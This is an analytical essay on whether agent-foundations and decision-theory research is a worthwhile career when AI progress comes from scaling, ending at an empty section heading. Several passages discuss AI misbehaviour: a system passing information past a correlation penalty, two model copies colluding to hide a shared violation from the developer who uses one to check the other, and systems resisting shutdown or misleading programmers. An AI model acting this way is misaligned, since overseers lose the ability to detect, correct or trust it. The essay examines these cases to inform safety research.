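# Is research in agent foundations and decision theory a sensible career bet when AI progress comes from scaling?

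## The choice, and the argument from scaling

Agent foundations research seeks precise, general accounts of agents, which are systems that model the world, choose between actions and pursue goals. It uses mathematics and analytic philosophy. Its best-known part is decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, including when others can predict or copy the chooser. The field took its present shape in the 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers called their programme highly reliable agent design. They hoped it would help with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the work is deconfusion, or making a muddled concept clear enough to reason with.

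Developers built frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at any given date, without starting from a theory of agents. These systems are neural networks, and developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training with more compute (arithmetic operations on chips) and more data while keeping broadly the same methods.

A mathematics graduate who wants to reduce the risk from AI could work on agent foundations. Another option is scaling-adjacent work, meaning safety research on, or directly for, the large trained systems that scaling produces, such as testing whether a chatbot conceals its reasons or devising training that makes it more honest. The graduate could also use statistics or geometry to explain what training has put inside these networks, which still involves proofs, but about trained networks. Capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able,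 whatever its motive, is not one of the options considered here, though results from any of the others could feed into it.

### What agent foundations studies

The standard list of problems comes from MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It groups four problems under highly reliable agent design and adds two other tasks: building agents that accept correction, and specifying goals worth pursuing.

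One problem is how to reason about a world that contains the reasoner. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that stands outside its environment. It receives one bit per turn, considers every computable process that could have produced the bits so far, gives simpler processes more weight, and predicts the next bit. A real machine is part of the world it predicts, so it should consider only worlds that contain it, and Solomonoff's scheme does not define that set. Goals raise a related problem. Suppose a designer asks a system for as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the system later models the world in quantum-mechanical terms, it needs a rule for finding atoms in the new model. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment in which a genetic algorithm was used to design an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks of its circuit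 board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have contained this solution.

Uncertainty about logical facts differs from uncertainty about the weather. A reasoner may know every part of a complicated machine that sends a ball down one of two chutes and still not know which chute the ball will take, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If statement A implies statement B, coherence requires P(A) ≤ P(B), and a reasoner would have to know every proof to satisfy this for every implication. A reasoner with finite time can't do that, so it needs another standard for what makes a guess about mathematics or a program's output reasonable.

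Decision theory enters because a chooser compares what would happen under each available action, but a deterministic program will take only one of them. It is unclear what "would happen" means for the actions it won't take. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If the second player is an exact copy of the first, standard causal reasoning still holds the copy's move fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, and so recommends defection. Both copies then defect and do worse than if both had cooperated. The reasoning varies one move while holding the other constant, even though the two cannot differ. A better theory has to settle whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, for example, or a player who makes the same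 choice only 98% of the time. Newcomb's problem, the classic puzzle about a chooser who faces a predictor, raises the same issue.

The remaining problem is trust in a more capable successor. A system that rewrites itself, or builds a better system, has to judge the result before letting it run. It cannot work out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be more capable. It must rely on a general argument that the successor's reasoning is sound because it is much like the system's own, which is sound. In formal logic that argument fails. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot use this argument to prove that a successor relying on the same one is sound.

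### Scaling and the bitter lesson

The best-known statement of the case for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing budget were constant, in which case they can improve a program only by building human knowledge into it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers encoding human understanding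 of the game.

The lesson is a criticism of relying on domain-specific knowledge to improve capability. It applies to agent foundations only by analogy, since nobody proposes a theory of logical uncertainty as a way to win at chess. Chess is also an awkward example because Soares and Fallenstein had used it five years earlier for nearly the opposite purpose. They argued that Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal solution, in terms of game trees and backtracking, showed later programmers what their shortcuts were approximating. The massive search that beat the experts in 1997 was a search through a structure Shannon had already described.

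### What has driven the progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute is the easiest to measure. According to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. Spending has also risen, and *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, estimates that the developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023.

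Growth in an input does not show that the input caused the progress. To test this, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Between the best early model and the best late one, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. In factors of ten, that is 3.7 against 0.9. The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

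Compute matters less away from the frontier. It explains only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and the compute major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. The study is also limited because its last top model, GPT-4.5, is not one of the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. The study's compute formula (six times parameters times training tokens) also describes pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text.

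Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less reliable. The usual measure is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year.

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.
- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about 6× from their main method, with intervals that run from 2× to 50× across model families.
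- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the institute's Technical Governance Team, gives 16× or 60× depending on how one averages.

Scher's simple method shows why the estimates vary so much. For each of several capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them over time. The compute needed fell 2× a year at one level and 30,000× at another. The median was 16×, and an average using weights he chose was nearly 60×. A critic of Scher's full post suspected that two models that used a lot of compute were behind the result. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16× and the weighted average was 44×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought a method with such a wide spread was unreliable. Scher doesn't rely on the headline figure either. Overall, he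 expected a 20× fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Part of the gap exists because people are measuring different things. Scher's figure is for catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Later developers can catch up partly by training small models on the output of large ones, so the figure doesn't show how fast the frontier would move if compute stayed fixed. Anson Ho, reviewing the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses at 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He also thinks that better data may account for much of this progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) cites researcher Beren Millidge's observation that developers now pay doctors and PhDs billions of dollars for worked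 examples of expert reasoning, so human knowledge has returned as training data despite the bitter lesson.

Algorithmic gains may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3×10¹⁶. When they projected these results to 2023 compute levels, the switch to the Transformer and a better ratio of data to model size accounted for 88% of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations while the projection runs to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the conventional model, C = A·T, with an extreme scale-dependent one, where C is capability, A the quality of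 the algorithms and T training compute. In the conventional model, better algorithms help without limit. In the scale-dependent model, they help only while T is larger than A, so if compute stops growing, capability levels off at T². The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because that was where everyone was heading.

Reinforcement learning is the other complication. In this later stage of training, the network attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used OpenAI's benchmark charts to compare using more compute for reinforcement learning with using more when a reasoning model answers. A gain that took 100 times more compute when answering typically took 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. The early increases in reinforcement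 learning were practical because developers started from almost nothing. Ord expected further increases to become impractical soon, leaving most later gains to come from longer and costlier answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this are limited and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

No slowdown has followed so far. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. This is consistent with Ord's claim, which was about where gains would come from and what they would cost, but it counts against equating scaling with ever larger pretraining runs. Epoch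 AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

So the premise is loosely true. Most progress at the frontier has come from compute, with help from better data and a few design changes whose benefits grow with compute. For the graduate, it matters more that none of the advances in these studies came out of agent foundations. Reinforcement learning does have a mathematical theory of agents that act on an environment to maximise reward, but it normally places the agent outside the environment, which is the simplification that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to remove.

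### The sceptical argument

From this history a sceptic can argue in four steps.

1. AI advanced without a theory of agents. The record supports this, but it leaves open what the theorists had to offer, and so what their research has produced.
2. So the theory was not needed to build capable AI. Builders can do without a theory that nonetheless describes what they built, which makes it important to test whether today's systems are agents in the theory's sense.
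3. So the theory will not be needed to make AI safe. Here everything depends on the path to impact, the chain of steps by which a piece of research would change what happens, and on whether any such path avoids designing the system from theory in the first place.
4. So a career in it is a poor bet. That depends on timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) and on the prospects for handoff, which means leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete. It depends too on what the other lines of work offer, on who is hiring, and on how the options compare in numbers.

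Soares and Fallenstein allowed for the first two steps in 2014. They wrote that it might be possible to build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them, and that application has often preceded theory. They also thought the flawed causal reasoning in the copy example seemed powerful enough to support smarter-than-human systems, which could then act in undesirable ways. But they rejected the move to step 3. In their view, building an aligned system requires theory that building a misaligned one does not, and certain insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

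The success of scaling therefore neither contradicts nor confirms their position. A sceptic can also reach step 3 by arguing that if experimenting on trained networks was enough to make them capable, it may also be enough to make them safe. Prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that assumes advanced AI will be built with known methods, is based on this hope.

### What "sensible" means

Step 4 doesn't specify what is at stake in the poor bet, and people who ask whether this career is sensible may have different stakes in mind.

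They may mean good for the world. In that case, the relevant quantity is marginal value, the difference one more person makes, rather than the value of the whole field. One more person may add little to a vital field and a great deal to a neglected long shot.

Or they may mean good for the person's livelihood, which includes pay, job security and career capital (skills, reputation and contacts that stay useful if the person changes field). Someone writing about decision theory in a philosophy department could do well on this measure without ever affecting an AI system.

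The work may also be worth doing for its own sake, as many people think number theory is. The sceptical argument doesn't weaken that reason, since the puzzle of the two copies is still interesting even though GPT-5 works without a solution to it. For a graduate who wants to reduce risk from AI, though, interest and income are reasons to expect to stay in the field, but not evidence that the work helps.

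## How theory is supposed to make AI safer

Defenders of agent foundations have given several accounts of who would use the theory and for what. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted these accounts into four arguments because defenders had often switched between them or left it unclear which one they meant. An objection that defeats one argument may not defeat the others.

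### Four arguments

The most modest argument is incidental utility. Studying agents improves someone's understanding of a topic that matters for safety, which helps them recognise a failure they would have missed, so the work has some value. Wei Dai, whose ideas helped start MIRI's line of decision theory, argued that decision theory could reveal failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. The argument is easy to defend because its claim is so weak, but it gives a graduate no reason to choose agent foundations over other work. It also fails if the research does more to make AI capable than to make it safe. Rice and Manheim report that Dai cited this danger as a reason he stopped doing decision theory research.

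Deconfusion is a stronger claim. Researchers study cases where the standard models of an agent break down, such as the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, and use the clearer concepts that result to predict, notice and fix safety problems, even without a finished theory. On this view, alignment is close to hopeless without those concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared the situation to planning a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. The approach is most likely to fail when researchers try to apply the concepts to a working system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that an imprecise theory can't support conclusions across so many steps, from ideal reasoning to machine learning and from there to advanced AI. Some deconfusion needs fewer steps. For example, people used to answer worries about dangerous AI by saying that someone could unplug it, overlooking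 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. In 2020, Ngo raised a different doubt, that safety research on machine learning also clears up muddled concepts and might do it better.

Precise specification requires a theory of rational agency exact enough that engineers could build an aligned agent from the ground up and know why it reasons as it does. They would have to find the theory, turn it into a program that runs on affordable hardware, and finish before somebody else builds advanced AI in another way. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that predicts as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is precise, but no computer can run it. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) cited AIXI as a theory close to MIRI's that didn't seem to have been useful for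 real systems. Timing is now the weakest part of the argument for precise specification, because scaling already gives developers a way to build capable AI.

In the prediction argument, researchers would apply the theory to an agent that somebody else had built, even a neural network whose workings nobody understands, and forecast roughly what it will do. Developers could then hold back a system if the forecast was bad. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had defended this argument, though critics often take it to be MIRI's goal. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does defend it.

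The last two arguments differ in how many AI systems people must be able to understand, and whose actions they must be able to predict, to a satisfying standard. Precise specification requires this for at least one advanced system, which engineers may choose, while prediction requires it for every system. Taken literally, the second requirement is impossible to meet, because Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1953 paper that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Wentworth wants a rougher kind of prediction, which he compares to the way physicists use statistical mechanics to calculate the pressure of a gas although they could never follow each molecule.

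A graduate who expects scaling to continue needs theory that applies to the particular systems developers train. Understanding some possible AI system isn't enough, because that system may be one that nobody builds. A theory of every possible system would be more general than necessary, since one that covered trained networks of roughly the present kind would be enough.

Rice and Manheim also combine three of the arguments in one formula. The programme is promising if AI safety matters, if safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and if at least one of these holds:

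- an imprecise theory helps with alignment;
- researchers can find a precise theory and use it for alignment;
- researchers can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

A sceptic who attacks the theory itself therefore has to rebut all three. But the condition about machine learning is too strict for a career decision, because one more researcher can add more value in the smaller field even if safety research on trained networks succeeds.

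### Small early choices

Dewey, who then led the funder Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave agent foundations about a 10% chance of being very helpful. He wrote that he and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the programme but had settled for a simple one. According to that case, advanced AI will have a huge effect, and people may be unable to intervene past some point. If designers lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason, the argument goes, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

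Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, replied to Dewey that this was a decent summary but changed the last point. He wrote that mistakes that seem small early in the design can leave a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of recording its length at the start. A program that copies the text continues until it reaches a zero. If the text is longer than the space reserved for it, the program overwrites the memory beyond that space, which attackers can exploit. Decades later this is still a major source of security holes, because so much other software relies on the convention.

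The example shows how long an early choice can last. It is weaker evidence that better theory would have prevented the mistake, since length-prefixed text was a known alternative. The designers did not foresee which of their many small choices would matter.

Soares didn't think an AI system had to be free of bugs or provably safe. He expected that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or else make it misaligned in a way its developers could easily see but couldn't repair in reasonable time. Basic theory was supposed to make the repair easier. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle uncertainty about logical facts as well as empirical ones, so people who understand logical uncertainty should understand such a system better. That would help them with many kinds of failure, such as a system that pushes towards extreme solutions, one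 whose goal matches the intended goal only while it is weak, or one that has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

Dewey asked which topic in the programme addressed which failure. Soares answered that there was usually no simple relationship between topics and failures. This makes his case hard to refute, because if logical uncertainty isn't tied to any one failure, it doesn't count against his case when engineers fix a failure without a theory of it. But Bayesian probability theory gives machine learning researchers principled reasons for some of their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This gives another way to judge his case, since it will count against him if machine learning researchers never adopt such a theory.

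### Definitions that survive optimisation

Wentworth wants mathematics for a more specific reason. When a system optimises hard for a proxy, the proxy tends to stop being a good measure of what it stood for. Wentworth calls a definition a "True Name" if it keeps its intended meaning under that kind of optimisation.

The difference between correlation and mutual information illustrates this. Suppose one part of an AI system reads a confidential quantity X and sends an output Y to another part. The developer wants Y to carry no information about X, so they penalise any correlation between the two during training. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose training settles on Y = X². The covariance is E[X³] − E[X]·E[X²] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0, so the penalty is zero. Yet Y still carries information about X, because X must be 0 whenever Y is 0. This can happen without any part of the system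 trying to cheat, because training favours any encoding that the penalty misses if the information is useful for the task.

Mutual information, a measure from Shannon's theory of communication, closes this gap. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y, and here it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent, and then no code lets the receiver use Y to guess X any better. A developer who could measure it exactly and keep it at zero would not have to anticipate particular tricks.

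Even so, the definition protects only the quantities the developer applies it to. Suppose X is a secret bit, K is a random bit, and the system sends K through one channel and X + K mod 2 through another. Either channel alone has zero mutual information with X, but the two together reveal it. A developer has to think of every channel, and the oscillator that used its circuit board as a radio shows how easy it is to overlook one.

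Theorists working on alignment hope to find definitions of "goal", "optimiser" and "agent" that are as good as Shannon's definition of information. Researchers could then search a trained network for an optimiser with unintended goals, without worrying that their definition had missed a dangerous one. Shannon's success shows how valuable such definitions would be, but not that they exist for these concepts.

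### Using theory on networks built without it

Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, applies this hope to today's AI. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, accepts that the scaling side correctly predicted that AI would come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks MIRI and Paul Christiano, the main theorist of prosaic alignment, both wrongly assumed that understanding intelligence would be useful mainly for building an aligned system from scratch. Ngo suggests that developers could instead build a neural network without understanding intelligence, then use such an understanding to align it. This is why he is now excited about agent foundations.

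Ngo blames the confusion partly on terminology. "Prosaic AI alignment" can mean aligning AI that developers build with known methods, which seems to be what Christiano intended, or using known methods to align AI. Readers who confuse the two meanings overlook the possibility that a familiar kind of system needs an unfamiliar alignment technique. Ngo also suggests that Christiano added to the confusion by treating building and aligning as successive steps. In practice, developers apply alignment techniques throughout the building process. A theory of agency could therefore influence which behaviour they reward, or what they look for inside a partly trained network, without supplying the network's design.

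An older worry at MIRI fits this version of the argument better than the original programme. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined a search through future moves, which its designers wrote and understood, with a learned network that judged moves in ways they didn't understand. MIRI's researchers feared that in more advanced systems the learned part would do most of the planning, and that goals would then form there too, where the designers couldn't see them. If that happens, a theory of planning and goals is useful for examining the learned part, regardless of who built it or how.

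So the sceptic can't conclude that theory isn't needed to make AI safe just because it isn't needed to build it. The same inference would have been wrong for steam engines. Engineers had working engines long before physicists had a mature theory of heat, and *How hard a problem is alignment* lists the new area of physics among the things people had to invent for them. But the essay also partly supports the sceptic. It estimates that the safety work on steam engines took 15,000–30,000 person-years over about two centuries, including 10,000–20,000 by boiler inspectors, and notes that inventing the physics wasn't the time-consuming part.

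An invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. For Ngo's version to work, several further things have to be true:

1. Trained networks contain goals and plans as fairly stable structures, and not just a large collection of habits that resembles a goal from outside.
2. Researchers can match the terms of the theory to those structures. A perfect definition of "goal" won't help someone who can't find the goal among billions of numbers.
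3. Developers can use the match to change what the network pursues, and the change lasts through further training.
4. The method is ready in time and cheap enough for developers to adopt.
5. Trial and error on trained networks would not have produced something as good anyway.

Theorists can work on definitions without settling any of these, but a graduate who wants to reduce risk needs all five. The second and third also require people who work directly with networks, so a pure theorist depends on colleagues with different skills to have an impact.

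Dai also worries that the theory might speed up AI. A participant in a discussion with Ngo suggested that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, may already have accelerated reinforcement learning by helping to make "reward" a meaningful quantity. Ngo has intuitions about why agent foundations would help alignment more than capabilities, but he conceded that his argument has a deep gap here. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, also thinks alignment and capabilities are probably intertwined.

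### The case for decision theory

Some defenders of decision theory study it to clear up confusion about good reasoning, and don't expect anyone to build it into a machine. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whom Rice and Manheim quote, gave this reason, known as deconfusion. The best current understanding of good reasoning has gaps around counterfactuals, coordination and "updatelessness" (keeping to the plan that would have looked best before some fact came to light). On his account, if the standard theory of choice gives bad advice in a case as simple as the puzzle of the two copies, researchers have misunderstood something about choice and can't be sure where else the mistake will show up.

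A more practical argument concerns AI systems that deal with one another. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, described the central case on the podcast AXRP (2023). Two companies or governments each build a system, and the systems then meet in a situation where they could gain by cooperating but might also come into conflict. The philosophers' strange cases also become ordinary with software, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and anyone who has a copy can predict what the others will do by running it.

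Threats show why prediction matters. Suppose one system demands 10 units from another and threatens, if refused, to destroy something worth 50 to the target, losing 1 itself in the process. A target that believes the threat and considers only the consequences from that point on will give in, since losing 10 is better than losing 50. A threatener that can predict this has a reason to make the threat, which it would lack if it predicted a refusal. A target that reliably refuses may therefore face fewer threats and do better overall, even though refusing looks irrational at the moment of choice. Dewey lists resistance to profitable threats among the programme's aims for decision theory. This is hard to achieve because the threatener can also commit itself, and if both sides commit, the target loses 50 and the threatener loses 1. The theory would also have to distinguish threats from ordinary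 hard bargaining.

Better cooperation between AI systems can harm people who aren't part of it. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to check the work of another. If each copy reasons that the other will choose as it does, both may keep quiet about a shared violation. The same reasoning that lets two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could help them here too, but harm the developer. For safety, knowing when systems will reason this way may be as important as knowing whether they should.

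Language models learn how to make choices from human writing and from whatever training rewards, and nobody gives them a decision theory to follow. Theorists could still influence them by working out which choices developers should train and test for, but developers would need to be confident that those choices were right.

Dewey preferred a different approach. He thought developers could train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system might also learn the rules of thumb that let people act sensibly while they are unsure which decision theory is correct, and could then help settle the theory later. This form of handoff works only if the AI is good at philosophy. A programmer can run code and a mathematician can check a proof, but there is no comparable test for an argument about which choice is rational. Developers might therefore not notice that an AI that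 is excellent at programming is unreliable at philosophy.

Dai has long held that people, including MIRI's researchers, are very bad at philosophy and strategy. If he is right, AI that learns philosophy from people will be bad at it too, and decision theorists should also trust their own conclusions less. His view gives a better reason to keep philosophical questions open, and to stop AI systems from making irreversible commitments about them, than to rush to answer them.

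### Is intelligence too messy?

Many critics doubt that a compact theory of intelligence exists. Rice and Manheim cite Christiano's intuition that the details of good reasoning are likely to be messy, and Shah's view that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to build on. In 2026, a critic told Ngo that physics-like theories of intelligence would have to rest on absurdly simplified assumptions, and that studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant.

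A theory with simplified assumptions can still be useful. First courses in mechanics leave out friction, and engineers add it back later because they can calculate how much it matters. Theorists of ideal agents can't yet calculate how far a trained network departs from the ideal, or how much that matters.

Ngo replied to the critic by asking whether anyone before Newton would have thought that physics could have a theory as simple and powerful as F = ma. He asked the same about Darwin and life, Turing and mathematical thought, and von Neumann and rational choice. A subject that has a simple theory looks messy until somebody finds it, so messiness is weak evidence that no such theory exists. He added that betting a field will stay messy has been a terrible idea in many cases, though not in all. Another participant pointed out that few people have seriously looked for such a theory of intelligence,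 compared with the effort that has gone into deep learning.

Ngo's list is almost no evidence of how often such searches succeed, because he chose the names for their success. A fair sample would include people like Clark Hull, a leading psychologist of the 1940s, who took Newton as his model and tried to derive behaviour from numbered postulates and equations. Psychologists had largely abandoned his system within a generation. AI has had similar failures, including the hand-built programs behind Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton also concluded from them that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. These selected failures don't establish a success rate either, but psychology and AI are much closer to the study of agents than planetary motion is.

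Sutton's conclusion still leaves room for theory, since a simple theory could explain how agents arise even if each agent is messy inside. Defenders of theory acknowledge the messiness. Soares advises people to be horrified in advance by complicated systems, which he compares to software that seems to run smoothly until somebody reads the code and finds decades-old hacks.

Ngo's examples also differ in what they let people do. Newton's laws let astronomers calculate where a particular planet would be a year later. Natural selection explains why animals have organs suited to their lives, but physicians still had to study the liver to learn what it does. A theory of agency like Darwin's might explain why training tends to produce networks that pursue goals, but leave open which goals a given network has. Turing's account of computation led immediately to a proof that no general method can tell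 whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which counts against the most ambitious form of the prediction argument. Expected utility theory is an exact standard for consistent choice, but people systematically depart from it.

Precise specification needs a theory like Newton's, which engineers can calculate with. Deconfusion could succeed with a theory like Darwin's, or with something less. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher whom Rice and Manheim quote, doubts that there is a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about what people use those words to describe, and he thinks AI safety is fairly hopeless while that confusion lasts. The messiness objection therefore mainly weakens the case for precise specification, which scaling had already weakened, and the case for the stronger forms of prediction.

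Newton also had decades of planetary observations to check his laws against. In *Agent foundations*, a researcher writes that his own work is neither really science, where a theory has to match observations, nor really mathematics, where theorems follow from axioms and need not describe anything real. Such work lacks the usual ways of finding out that an elegant idea is wrong. Others in the field aim for testable predictions about current systems, and trained networks now give them far more to observe than MIRI had in 2014.

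## What the research has produced

MIRI's theorists judged their work mainly by whether it gave a precise and sensible answer where earlier theories gave a bad one or none. Three of their results illustrate this standard: a new theory of choice, a proof that programs can cooperate, and a rule for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### Functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the person to take both. She has gone away, and the person must now take either box B alone or both boxes.

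In causal decision theory, a person compares what each act would cause. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Nothing the person does now can change p, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. But the predictor can follow this argument too, so people who accept it usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

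Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good they would be as news about the world. Someone who takes only box B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore ranks taking one box higher, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. But it seems to give the wrong ranking in other cases. In one, smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Deciding to smoke would be bad news because it suggests the person has the lesion, so the theory appears to rank abstaining higher, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

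*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a single rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The rule treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and selects the output that would have the best results. A good predictor has in effect computed the same function, much as two unconnected calculators give the same answer to the same sum. Changing the person's output therefore changes the prediction too, so taking one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. The lesion doesn't depend on the function, so it stays the same whatever the output, and the rule recommends smoking.

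The formal difference from causal decision theory is small:

- Causal: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a)].
- Functional: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's beliefs, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes only the variables that depend on it. Causal decision theory uses it to set the physical act, while functional decision theory uses it to set the output of the decision function. The answer depends on G, and the paper gives no general method for drawing it. Scientists can work out causes by experiment, but nobody knew how to work out what else would differ if a function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

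In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains his objections to the paper proposing the theory, which he refereed for a philosophy journal. He asked for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz works on decision theory and finds some of the theory's advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you, and you know that nobody will ever blackmail you again. According to Schwarz, under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it isn't one of your options.

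Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of the theory do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. He grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should count the blackmail its reputation prevents. But that engineer could instead build a causal decision theorist that cares about others, or has enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin and refuse blackmail without a new theory of choice.

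In January 2019, a reader replied under the review that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a person who would refuse never faces blackmail, so the case in which refusing does worse is impossible. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, that case is possible but rare, and the reader concluded that functional decision theory still does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He accepted that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this was the right test of a decision theory.

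Even rare mistakes by the blackmailer matter, because ruin costs far more than paying. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges 1% of people, those who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, and those who would pay lose 99 cents. Yudkowsky and Soares weigh such mistakes in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Their method, applied here, recommends paying unless the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. So the theories give sharply different advice in Schwarz's case, but only if the blackmailer almost never errs.

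His technical objection is harder to answer. A function that outputs "one box" could not have output "two boxes", any more than 2 + 2 could have been 5. Evaluating the option the function won't choose therefore means supposing something mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. An engineer who wants to program the theory can't ignore this problem, though someone asking what it would be rational to do at the moment of choice can perhaps rely on intuition.

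Few academic philosophers have accepted the theory. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly because the rationality community, the online circle around Yudkowsky's writings, took it very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish a companion paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares in 2020. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as at an impasse, each holding to its own intuitions. AI researchers have used Newcomb-like problems to test language models, but running such a test doesn't require accepting functional decision theory.

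### Cooperation by proof

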